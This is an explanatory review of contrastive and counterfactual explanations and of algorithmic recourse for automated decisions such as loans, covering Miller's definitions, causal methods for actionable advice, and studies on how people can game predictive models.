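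Miller proves that changing all the contrastive causes together would bring about the foil, provided they are consistent with one another. In this example both changes are necessary. A bee without a stinger would still have four wings, and nothing in the table has that combination, so the program would output "unknown".

The third condition brings Miller's account somewhat closer to Lewis's again, because it refers to a hypothetical situation in which the foil happens, as it almost has to when there is only one picture. For this program, the definition also picks out the same changes as a counterfactual explanation would. The table contains only one kind of fly, so a search for the nearest record that the program labels "fly" would also have to remove the stinger and two of the wings.

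In less simple cases, the two kinds of explanation can differ, because Miller's definition has no measure of distance. For an applicant who earns £30,000, incomes of £45,000 and £450,000 could both serve as the second half of a pair if the bank's program would approve the applicant at either income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's method would return the smaller change.

Miller also proves that if P and Q are the only possible outcomes, the contrastive causes involve exactly the same variables as the ordinary causes of P. A loan program that can only approve or refuse meets this condition. So adding "rather than approved" to the applicant's question does not shorten the list of causes the way adding "rather than a fly" did. It only adds the values that would have led to approval.

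### What the person already knows

Miller defines a contrastive explanation as a contrastive cause that tells a particular person something new. He represents what the person knows as a set of situations they consider possible. The person must already accept that P happened and Q did not, and must be unsure about the explanation until they hear it.

Suppose the program answers "unknown" for a picture of a spider that has lost a leg. Someone knows that the animal has eight eyes and no stinger, but not how many legs it has, and asks why the program did not say "spider". The explanation is the pair "seven legs, eight legs". An ordinary explanation would mention only the seven legs and leave the person to find out how many legs a spider should have.

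The definition can also yield no explanation. In another of Miller's examples, someone asks why a planning program chose one action rather than another, but could work out the answer from what they already know about its goals and actions. No answer counts as an explanation because it would tell them nothing new. Miller finds this sensible, though it assumes that people notice everything that follows from what they know.

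### This time and last time

Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. A counterfactual question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is hypothetical. A bi-factual question has the form "Why P this time but Q last time?", where both things happened. Miller called these "alternative" and "congruent" questions in an earlier version of the paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). The later name "counterfactual" departs from the survey's rule because it is based on the foil being hypothetical.

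For a bi-factual question, the definition involves two real situations and no imaginary one. If the program labels one picture "bee" and another "fly", the answer is again the stinger and the wings. If the program changed between the two occasions, for instance because its developers retrained it on new data, the explanation can also include the difference between the two versions.

Miller knew of no earlier work in explainable AI on such questions, although people do ask them. In one study of doctors using an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care, some wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Someone who was refused a loan when a neighbour got one might want the same kind of comparison, and Lipton's condition suits such comparisons well.

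### Did Miller propose a new name?

Miller complains that most programs for answering "why not?" questions offer "counterfactual solutions, not contrastive". The programs produce either a case in which the foil happens or separate full explanations of the fact and the foil, and people have to find the difference themselves. He concedes that finding the difference may be trivial for a computer, but considers it a crucial step in helping people understand a decision.

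The complaint applies to a program that prints an entire altered record, but not to the bank's sentence about £45,000, which gives only what differs between the two records, the actual income and the income that would have led to approval. By Miller's standard, that sentence is already contrastive. He seems to agree, since the introduction to the 2021 paper describes Wachter and her co-authors as arguing for "contrastive explanations".

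Miller does not go so far as to propose that everyone rename counterfactual explanations, either in the 2021 paper or in the survey's opening sections, where he discusses contrastive explanation and its use in AI. He uses "contrastive" for a broader category that includes bi-factual explanations, and even writes of "contrastive counterfactual explanation".

Other researchers connected Miller's work to the name. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) cites his survey for the idea that people ask "Why P rather than Q?", and his paper on structural models for the advantages of answering in that form. It then defines contrastive explanations as the plausible inputs for which a model would give a different prediction. Most of the field calls these counterfactual explanations. Under this definition, the explanation is the altered input rather than the difference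 between it and the original, so it omits the step that Miller thought crucial.

The link between the two ideas was common by then. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), by the three researchers who had proposed counterfactual explanations the year before, draws on Miller's survey to recommend contrastive explanations, but acknowledges that the usefulness of contrastive theories "remains debated". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) presents counterfactual explanations as embodying Miller's principles. Neither paper shows that Miller asked for a change of name.

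### Forest fires and a faulty foundation

Miller's definition inherits the faults of the definition of explanation on which it is based. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, note that he used Halpern and Pearl's original definition, which Halpern has since revised. In a standard example, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire. Someone who has no information about any of this, not even whether there was a fire, asks what would explain a fire. The original definition yields no explanation, because it requires the person to be certain that the fire occurred. The revised definition yields the natural explanations, lightning or a dropped match.

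A second example uses the contrastive question of why there was a fire rather than no fire. Lightning is still enough to start the fire, but a match now needs spilled benzine as well. Someone knows that lightning struck and that if anybody dropped a match, there was benzine. One answer Miller's definition allows is that nobody dropped a match, whereas somebody would have dropped one if there had been no fire. McAreavey and Liu call this answer "seemingly nonsensical".

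The problem comes from the original definition, which requires an explanation to include a cause and to be new information. The lightning is a cause but not new information, so the definition combines it with a fact that is, such as the absence of a match. Miller's definition uses parts of explanations, and here it includes the missing match but not the lightning.

McAreavey and Liu propose two replacements. One uses Halpern's revised definition, and the other uses a definition by Jan Borner, who thinks Halpern's revision still requires too much of people. Under that revision, an explanation can leave out the benzine because a perfect reasoner would deduce it from the match, which Borner compares to confronting people with riddles. Both replacements avoid the nonsensical answer in the second forest-fire example. The one based on Halpern's revision gives the match as the only informative explanation,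 and the one based on Borner's definition gives the match or the benzine.

They also show that all three versions are built the same way. Each combines part of an explanation of the fact with part of an explanation of the foil, where the two parts give different values to the same variables and include as many variables as possible. This construction can use any definition of ordinary explanation, but it does not fix a bad one. The proof requires that the fact and the foil cannot both be true, which Miller had assumed in his discussion but not written into his theorem.

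McAreavey and Liu suggest applying these definitions to counterfactual explanations in machine learning. They accept that changing a record can reveal causes of a prediction, but leave open how far those causes are also explanations. They also leave open what the various distance measures contribute, since researchers have often given little justification for them.

### Pancakes and search-and-rescue drones

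If people want contrasts, they should prefer contrastive answers, or at least benefit from them. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, tested this prediction with programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, about why the program did something rather than an alternative, from counterfactual questions, about something it did not do.

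In Winikoff's example, a program fetches its own staff card to get into the office kitchen for coffee. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the program prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's card?", two parts are enough: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own. Winikoff also compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and actions. Once the full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant, however long the full ones became.

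For the experiment, Winikoff recruited people online and showed them three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none. Of 161 responses, Winikoff discarded 30 because participants failed attention checks and 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104.

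At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality or level of detail of their explanations.

The contrastive group did trust both systems more than the full-explanation group did. These are the median scores on a five-point scale:

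| | No explanation | Full | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.5 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

Winikoff gives the two medians for full explanations in the opposite order elsewhere in the paper, but the contrastive scores are higher either way. The differences between full and contrastive explanations were statistically significant (p = 0.009 for the robot and p = 0.042 for the drone). Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

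The contrastive group also had a stronger sense of understanding the system than the full-explanation group, but only in one of six scenarios (p = 0.041). With six separate tests, one such result could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives some reason to choose a contrastive explanation over a full one, but little reason to think it improves understanding. More trust is also a benefit only if the system deserves it.

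Winikoff suspects that some of the contrastive explanations used the wrong foil. In one scenario, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation contrasted this with tossing it in the air. The explanation therefore left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which someone who had never thought of tossing it might have wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting people state the foil themselves. A bank has less need to ask applicants for a foil, because someone who asks why it refused a loan almost certainly hoped for approval.

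## Turning an explanation into advice

An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval may well treat that figure as a target. But nothing in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's search prevents it from proposing a change of age or race. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, replaced it with a search for changes that people can actually make. The model itself stays fixed. If x is the person's record and a is a set of changes to it, the task is to solve

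min over a:  cost(a; x),  subject to h(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x).

A(x) is the set of changes feasible from x. For example, people can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and can go from five credit cards to four but not to half a card.

The method works for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and approve anyone whose total is high enough. It uses an integer-programming solver, a program that searches combinations of discrete choices. The solver returns either the easiest feasible change or a proof that none exists. The earlier search provides no such proof, so if it returns a change of race, it may have missed a feasible change.

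Each person receives a "flipset", a list of alternative ways to reverse the decision. One person who was refused credit could have been approved by raising their latest payment from $0 to $790, or by raising it to $515 and having one more month with a zero balance.

Ustun and colleagues also used the method to audit classifiers. They trained several versions of a model on records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying how strongly the training favoured using few features. The versions made about the same number of errors, but some left people with no feasible way to get credit. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted, which customers cannot change once they have defaulted. A lender could replace it with a record of recent defaults.

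All of this depends on the expression x + a, which adds the changes a to the record x and leaves every other feature unchanged. In their survey of recourse, Karimi and colleagues call this the assumption of independently manipulable features. Ustun and colleagues recognized part of the risk, which is that a flipset doesn't list every feature, so someone could make the recommended changes, unknowingly alter another feature and be refused again. They suggested telling people which features must not change, or recommending larger changes to leave a margin. But a warning is not much use if the recommended change itself alters the other feature, and the right margin depends on how much that feature changes.

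### A raise that adds to savings

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show the problem with a loan applicant who has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank's program grants a loan when

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000.

The applicant's total is $200,000. The nearest changed inputs are a salary of $100,000 with the same balance, or a balance of $30,000 with the same salary.

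Now suppose that people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary, so that

balance := 0.3 × salary + U.

We can compute the effect of a raise in three steps: abduction, action and prediction. The applicant's U is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If we set the salary to $85,000 and keep U fixed, the balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is exactly $225,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the total directly and another $1.50 through the balance, so a raise of $10,000 covers the shortfall of $25,000.

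| | Salary | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Explanation that changes salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Explanation that changes balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise to $85,000, savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise to $100,000, savings follow | $100,000 | $32,500 | $262,500 |

Both explanations are true, since the program would approve either record. But an applicant who took the first one as advice would wait for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary. To match the record in that explanation exactly, they would also have to save none of the extra money.

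The advice in this case is wasteful but works, while in another example from the same paper it may fail. A team wants to increase the yield of a rice paddy, mainly by choosing where to put it. A model predicts the yield from altitude, temperature, water supply and other inputs. An explanation might recommend higher ground with the temperature unchanged. But if every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, moving the paddy uphill would also make it colder, and the predicted yield might be no better than before.

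*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a numerical example. A lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the explanation is that an income of 1.5 would have been enough. But suppose the applicant's spending rises by α for each extra unit of income. They then need a raise of 0.5/(1 − α). If α is one half, they need a raise of 1, and the recommended raise of 0.5 leads to another refusal. If α is 1 or more, no raise will be enough.

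### When following the explanation is safe

Suppose a person changes exactly the features that differ between their record and the one the explanation describes. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, this is guaranteed to produce the described record, and therefore approval, if and only if none of those features affects any other feature.

The reason is simple. If nothing lies downstream of the changed features, the person's new record is the one in the explanation, which the program approves. If something does, its value will generally change too, and the person arrives at a different record. The program may still approve that record, as it does after the raise to $100,000, but the explanation gives no assurance of it. (The proof sets aside special cases, such as an equation that is flat over the relevant range.)

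In the loan example, the balance affects no other feature, so the advice to save another $5,000 is safe. A bank could give only this kind of advice, but then it could never suggest a better-paid job. When a change would affect other features, the applicant could also work to keep those features fixed, but the distance between the two records doesn't measure that effort.

### Searching for actions instead of records

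The alternative that Karimi and colleagues propose is to search for an action directly. The two problems look similar:

Nearest inputs:  min over x′:  d(x, x′),  subject to h(x′) = approved.

Minimal intervention:  min over a:  cost(a; x),  subject to h(x_a) = approved and a feasible.

In the second problem, a is an intervention such as do(salary := $85,000), and x_a is the structural counterfactual, the record this person would have after the action and all its effects. The cost covers only what the person does, so the additional $3,000 in savings adds nothing to it, because it follows from the raise. The recourse survey calls an action found this way a consequential recommendation.

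Karimi and colleagues prove that the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than acting on an explanation, provided that acting on the explanation is feasible and works. This is almost true by definition, since the search for that intervention considers acting on the explanation along with all the other options. The practical value of this search depends on having the right causal model.

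They compared the two approaches on a well-known set of German credit records, using gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period. The model classed one 32-year-old man, with credit of $1,938 over 24 months, as a risky customer. The nearest changed record differed only in his age, which was 38. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort than waiting six years. For 50 people whom the models had classed as risky, acting on the explanations took on average 39% more effort than the easiest intervention when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

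These figures show how much effort people would save if the causal equations were correct. Karimi and colleagues estimated the equations by fitting straight lines to the data, and no borrower tried the advice.

An ordinary intervention may also be the wrong model of what someone does. The operation do(balance := $30,000) cuts the balance's link to salary. But someone who borrows $5,000 from their family can keep saving 30% of their pay, so adding $5,000 to the balance's equation is more accurate than replacing it. A rice grower who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse, however, does cut the link between altitude and temperature. The method can handle both kinds of action, but someone has to decide which applies. It also allows for features that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score.

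### Features are not actions

To increase their income, people have to do something such as change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these has other effects. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, made this point about both counterfactual explanations and the lists of main reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. Suppose a lender looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who finds a better-paid job may reach the recommended income and still be refused, because their length of employment has gone back to zero. An applicant who stays and waits for a raise may need less income than the lender recommended, because their length of employment has grown in the meantime.

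Minimal interventions have this difficulty too. Changing jobs sets two features at once, so do(income := $85,000) does not describe it. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge such cases and leave them to later work.

Barocas and colleagues identify three more assumptions. One is that the data can show which changes are comparable. Explanations usually scale each feature by its spread among past applicants, so one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year of employment, while another uses $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard the changes are for a given applicant. Someone with a job offer may find it easier to raise their income by $5,000 than to wait six months, but someone who would have to work punishing hours for those six months to get the same raise might as well wait.

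Lenders also have to assume that the loan decision is unrelated to the rest of a person's life. A person who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one to get a loan.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, gives a simple yes or no, and always responds to a feature in the same direction. A model might score people higher after two to four years in their job than after five, so an applicant could stay too long. And an explanation of how to get a loan may not help someone who would only accept a low interest rate.

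A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox because explanations are supposed to give people more control over their lives, but the lender would have to intrude on their privacy to provide good ones. A detailed causal model of an applicant's life would seem to have the same problem.

### No guarantee without the equations

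A more basic difficulty with the causal approach is that hardly anyone knows the structural equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action will work if it affects other features, regardless of how much data they have or what type it is.

An example from Plečko and colleagues shows why. Let X be 0 or 1 and let W be a score, with a bank that approves anyone whose W is at least 1. (It may help to read X as whether someone has taken a budgeting course and W as a measure of how they manage money.) U is a background term that follows a bell curve around 0. There are two possible worlds:

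World A:  W := X + U.

World B:  W := U if X = 0, and W := 1 − U if X = 1.

In both worlds, scores are centred on 0 for people who have not taken the course and on 1 for people who have, with the same spread. The bell curve is symmetrical, so adding U and subtracting it give the same distribution. Even a randomised trial of the course would produce identical results in A and B.

An applicant who hasn't done the course and has a score of 0.5 has a U of 0.5. In world A, the course would raise their score to 1.5 and the bank would approve them. In world B, their score would still be 0.5 and the bank would refuse them again. We could distinguish the worlds only by comparing the same person with and without the course, which Holland's Fundamental Problem rules out.

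A bank could still give advice that is likely to work, and Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues offer two ways to find it. Both require a causal graph, a diagram of which features directly affect which others, and both assume that no hidden factor affects more than one feature.

Their first method assumes that each feature is some function of its causes plus a bell-shaped background term, as in world A. Instead of choosing one function, it averages over the many that fit the data. This gives a range of possible results for each action, and the method recommends an action only if

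average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of the score),

where 0.5 is the score needed for approval. A larger γ makes the advice safer but usually more expensive.

Their second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of the action on people who share the applicant's values on every feature that the action would not affect. This moves the question down one level of Pearl's hierarchy, from what would happen to this person to what happens on average to people like them. In the course example, that average is the same in both worlds.

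They tested the methods on simulated loan data with seven variables, for which they knew the true equations. With a simple linear classifier, the results were as follows (the cost is the size of the change as a percentage of the feature's range):

| How the method predicts the effect of an action | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of straight-line equations | 19% | 15.4 |
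| One set of flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

Here, advice based on a single estimated set of equations asked for slightly smaller changes than the best possible advice, and it usually failed. With two other classifiers, the gap between methods was much smaller, and the single-equation methods succeeded between 80% and 94% of the time. All the methods used the correct causal graph, which a real bank might not have.

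In *Feature Attribution and Recourse via Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) also don't need the equations. They recommend the easiest action that has a high enough probability, such as 90%, of reversing the decision for people like the applicant. To estimate this probability from past records, they use a causal graph and assume that improving a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. This assumption would rule out world B, where people with very high scores would lose their approval by taking the course. But worlds A and B produce the same data, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject.

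Galhotra and colleagues also compared their method's advice with that of Ustun and colleagues' older method on simulated data. The new method recommended improving the applicant's credit history, because this improved other features as well. The older method treated the features as independent and recommended working on several of them, such as savings, housing and credit limit.

### More than one causal graph

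The causal graph may also be uncertain. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant with savings and debts. People with more savings tend to have less debt, but the data cannot show whether savings help people pay off debt or debt prevents them from saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails if the other is true. An applicant who changes both savings and debt gets the mortgage either way, with slightly more effort.

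Li and colleagues turn this into a general method. It lists every graph that fits the data equally well, estimates equations for each one and looks for the action that takes the least effort and works under all of them. Sometimes no action does. For example, if the applicant can change only their savings and the bank looks only at debt, saving more won't help under the graph in which debt affects savings, because it leaves the debt unchanged. A second version of the method therefore requires an action to work under only a certain share of the graphs.

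The looser requirement makes the advice less reliable. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, the strict version found advice for 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them. When an action had to work under only 80% of the graphs, 436 people received advice, but it worked for only 184. With 20 equally weighted graphs, an action can pass while failing under four of them, one of which may be the true graph. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the estimated models, so a bank that ran this check would not have detected the failures.

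In a simulated loan study, the strict version did better when applicants could change their savings directly. It found advice for about 94% of them, and about 99% of that advice worked. When applicants could not change their savings directly, it found advice for only 20%. Li and colleagues assume throughout that the true graph is on the list and that no hidden factor affects more than one feature.

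### The second attempt

A structural counterfactual may not work as advice, even if it is computed from the true equations. It holds the background terms fixed, so it describes how the first application would have gone. The applicant wants to know how the next one will go, and some of those terms may have changed by then.

Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a student who fails an exam and can retake it two weeks later. The score is

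T := X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

where X is 1 if the student attended office hours and 0 if not, and the other three terms follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 1 or more is a pass. The student skipped office hours and scored 0. Had they attended, with everything else the same, they would have scored exactly 1 and passed.

The retake is less certain because the student's stress and sleep may change, even though their ability will not. If stress and sleep are drawn again from the same bell curves, the score after attending office hours is centred on 1, and the chance of passing is one half. If the student is more anxious than before and sleeping badly, the chance is lower still.

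This makes prediction harder, but it also provides new evidence, because a university can observe both a student's first attempt and their retake. Plečko and colleagues call such records "recourse data" and use them to estimate how closely the two attempts are related. Without these records, they have to assume both the form of that relationship and that the changeable background terms keep the same distribution. With them, they can test the assumed form and, if it fails, estimate the effects of an action without it. This approach seems a promising way around the 2020 result for practical purposes, although it gives probabilities, not guarantees, and lenders would have to follow up with the people they advise.

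Actions also take time to work. In the salary example, the equation adds $3,000 to the balance as soon as the raise arrives, but real savings build up over months. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, criticises earlier causal methods for ignoring such delays and uses the causal graph to include time in the cost of an action.

The longer an applicant takes to make the recommended changes, the more likely the lender is to have changed its model. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain their models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had suggested treating an explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model is now different. This would protect applicants from changes to the model, but it would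 not obviously protect those whose other features had changed in the meantime, unless the promise covered those changes too.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) addresses cases where applicants compete for a limited number of places, so advice can go out of date when other applicants improve. The method trains a program by trial and error to recommend changes that should remain sufficient for a chosen period, so that people can reapply when they are ready.

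*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) examines how advice and retraining affect each other. It uses a structural causal model to trace how people's responses to advice change their features and their real outcomes, and it gives conditions under which a lender can efficiently compute a policy that remains stable after people respond. The lender must know the causal model, and the paper leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work.

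## Advice that changes the prediction but not the outcome

Even if a lender knew exactly how an applicant's features affect one another, its advice could still go wrong by changing the model's prediction but not the outcome. An applicant might raise their score without becoming any more likely to repay.

A medical example makes this easier to see. A hospital wants to keep infected visitors out but cannot observe infections directly, so it uses a model that predicts infection from coughing. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the equations are

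infection := exposure × (1 − vaccination)

cough := infection

prediction := cough.

Exposure leads to infection unless the person has had the vaccine, and infection causes a cough. One visitor was exposed without having had the vaccine. They are now infected and coughing, and the hospital turns them away. We can compute what would have happened if they had suppressed the cough, or if they had had the vaccine before the exposure:

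| | Infection | Cough | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | infected |
| do(cough := 0) | yes | no | not infected |
| do(vaccination := 1) | no | no | not infected |

Both imagined rows are correct structural counterfactuals. Either action is enough to change the prediction, but only the vaccine prevents the infection.

A search for the minimal intervention also aims to change the prediction, so it would recommend cough medicine whenever that is easier than vaccination. Karimi and colleagues' guarantee applies even to this advice. A cough affects no other feature, so suppressing it is certain to get the visitor in.

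A loan applicant who borrows $5,000 from their family may reach the bank balance that the program requires, but they now have another debt and are probably no more likely to repay the bank.

### Aiming at the outcome

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a favourable prediction "acceptance" and a favourable state of the world "improvement". Gaming a predictor means achieving acceptance without improvement.

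People can game a model through features other than symptoms. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) describes an insurer whose model gives minivan owners a lower risk score because defensive drivers tend to own minivans. A reckless driver can get a lower risk score by buying a minivan, without driving any more safely.

One solution is to make the model rely less on such features, but they are often highly predictive, so the model would become less accurate. König and colleagues leave the model free to use them and change the advice instead. Let Y = 1 be the favourable outcome, such as being free of infection or repaying a loan. Their method solves

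min over a:  cost(a; x),  subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ,

where γ is the required chance of improvement, for example 95%. The method recommends only actions that affect causes of Y, since any other action would take effort without raising this probability.

The constraint involves a probability even when the equations are known, because nobody has observed Y for this person. The abduction step has to weight both possible values of Y by their probability given the person's record. If only the causal graph is known, a second version of the method uses the average effect on similar people, as Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues had done. In the vaccine example, similar people might be everyone with the same postcode.

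König and colleagues require improvement but not acceptance. Requiring both would add nothing where improvement already leads to acceptance, and elsewhere it would hide useful actions from people merely because the model's prediction doesn't reflect their effects.

### When improvement brings acceptance

People still want the decision reversed, so König and colleagues work out when improvement also brings acceptance. Suppose a model accepts anyone whose score is above t, and that the average score of people who have followed the advice equals their chance of improvement, γ. Let η be the share whom the model accepts. Their scores are at most 1, and everyone else's are at most t, so

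γ ≤ η + (1 − η) × t,  and therefore  η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With a threshold of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, while a 75% chance guarantees only 50%.

The average score does equal γ for the group version of the method if the model was initially as accurate as possible, no hidden factor affects more than one variable, and people's new records resemble some in the training data. Under these conditions, changing a cause of the outcome does not change the relationship between the features and the outcome. Cough medicine does change it, because an infected person who takes the medicine can stop coughing and still be infected.

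The individual version needs a model that also uses the person's earlier record. In a small example, X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂. Each step adds 0 or 1, and X₂ cannot go above 2. Someone with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2 must have gained a point at both steps, so raising X₁ to 1 raises their Y from 1 to 2. But a person with a Y of 1 could also have the new record, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, so a model that uses only this record can't establish that Y has improved.

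### Commits, degrees and cough drops

König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice in four simulated settings, with 10 runs of 200 people each. In one, an employer predicts whether applicants are senior-level programmers. Experience and education cause skill, and skill affects activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Another setting, loosely based on a real screening model, predicts Covid infection from causes such as vaccination and symptoms such as fever. These are the results when both causal methods knew the true equations and aimed for a 95% chance of success:

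| Setting | Type of advice | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by a refitted model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programmers | Minimal intervention | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programmers | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid | Minimal intervention | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
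| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

The first two kinds of advice were for programmers to polish their GitHub profiles, for example by adding commits (saved changes to code). The improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or more experience, which König and colleagues counted as about a hundred times as much effort as the minimal intervention. They chose these effort values themselves, so the exact ratio means little, but a degree does take more work than a batch of commits.

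As expected, the method with the true equations and a 95% target improved about 95% of people. The other methods did much worse, even when every feature was a cause of the outcome and gaming was therefore impossible. People who followed a counterfactual explanation improved only 41% of the time, and those who followed the minimal intervention improved 49% of the time. Both methods aimed for a score just high enough for acceptance, and a score of 0.5 means roughly an even chance of a good outcome.

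The refitted models in the table were trained on the same data, before anyone had acted on the advice. König and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed only at acceptance. This conclusion is too strong for the Covid setting, where the refitted models nearly always accepted them.

### Should people learn how to game a model?

A visitor whom the hospital turns away could reasonably object that the hospital made a decision about them, and that they are entitled to know what would have changed it, whether or not it would have changed their health. König and colleagues considered a version of this objection in 2021, which was that if explanations should be as faithful to the model as possible, they should reveal that people can game it.

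They reply that people want explanations for different purposes. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to see how the model works, including its faults. For example, if a model wrongly associates a person's country of origin with Covid, that person should learn that a different country would have lowered their predicted risk, even though they can't act on this. Someone who wants to know what to do next needs advice that takes account of the world as well as the model. König and colleagues would give people both kinds of explanation, the first on request, but would guarantee a favourable decision only to those who follow advice that leads to improvement.

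They argue that a guarantee for gaming would be "a binding commitment to misclassification". The hospital would have to admit people it knew were infected. Without a guarantee, people might spend time and money on changes that the next model ignores.

This seems a good reason not to promise admission to people who take cough drops, but a weaker reason not to mention cough drops at all. In a version of the Covid example with explicit equations, about 5% of the visitors whom the model rejects are healthy. They have nothing to improve, and suppressing a harmless symptom would correct the model's mistake. König and colleagues acknowledge that the model classifies these people correctly afterwards, and that gaming may be justified when a predictor operates in a morally questionable way. Disclosure also fits the right to an explanation in European law better than advice on how to become a better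 borrower, which would not by itself help anyone contest a decision.

### When many people follow the advice

If only one visitor takes cough drops, the model hardly needs to change, but the effects are larger if everyone does. In König and colleagues' equations, half of the visitors are vaccinated. Vaccinated visitors are free of Covid in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for the others, and symptoms match infection 95% of the time. The original model refuses everyone with symptoms. Once these people suppress their symptoms, the model's accuracy for them falls from about 95% to about 5%.

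König and colleagues then refitted the model on equal numbers of records from before and after people acted. The new model refused all unvaccinated people, with or without symptoms. Taking cough drops now reversed a refusal only for people who were already vaccinated. By these equations, they make up about one in eight of those originally refused.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this problem more generally in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They call advice "performatively valid" if the best refitted model still accepts every record that the original model accepted, no matter how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that if no hidden factor affects more than one variable, advice can lose this validity in only two ways. The first is that the advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome, as with the cough. The second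 is that the model or the advice depends on such an effect, even if people change only causes.

The second way is less obvious, and their example again involves programmers. Applicants' autonomy is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer cannot observe it. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without a degree, only the qualified are active.

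At first, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the employer accepts them all. It rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, whose autonomy must be below 0.55. Suppose everyone it rejected gets a degree and becomes active on GitHub. Only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, about 18% of them, are now qualified. On paper, these new graduates all look just like the earlier ones. If they make up a fifth of the graduates in the new data, only about 48% of graduates are qualified, and the refitted model rejects every graduate, including people who had degrees from the start.

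A degree did help some of these applicants, but an 18% chance of becoming qualified is poor. If the individual version of the improvement-focused method required, say, a 75% chance, it would not recommend a degree here. The group version could go wrong, because it would predict the 55% average for all graduates.

König and colleagues identify two conditions under which advice to change only causes remains valid. In the first, the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh before the next decision, as stress and sleep might be in Plečko and colleagues' exam example. In the second, these influences stay the same and the equations have a suitable form, such as a sum of the causes and a background term. A person's old and new records then carry the same information about those influences, so knowing that the person followed advice reveals nothing more about them.

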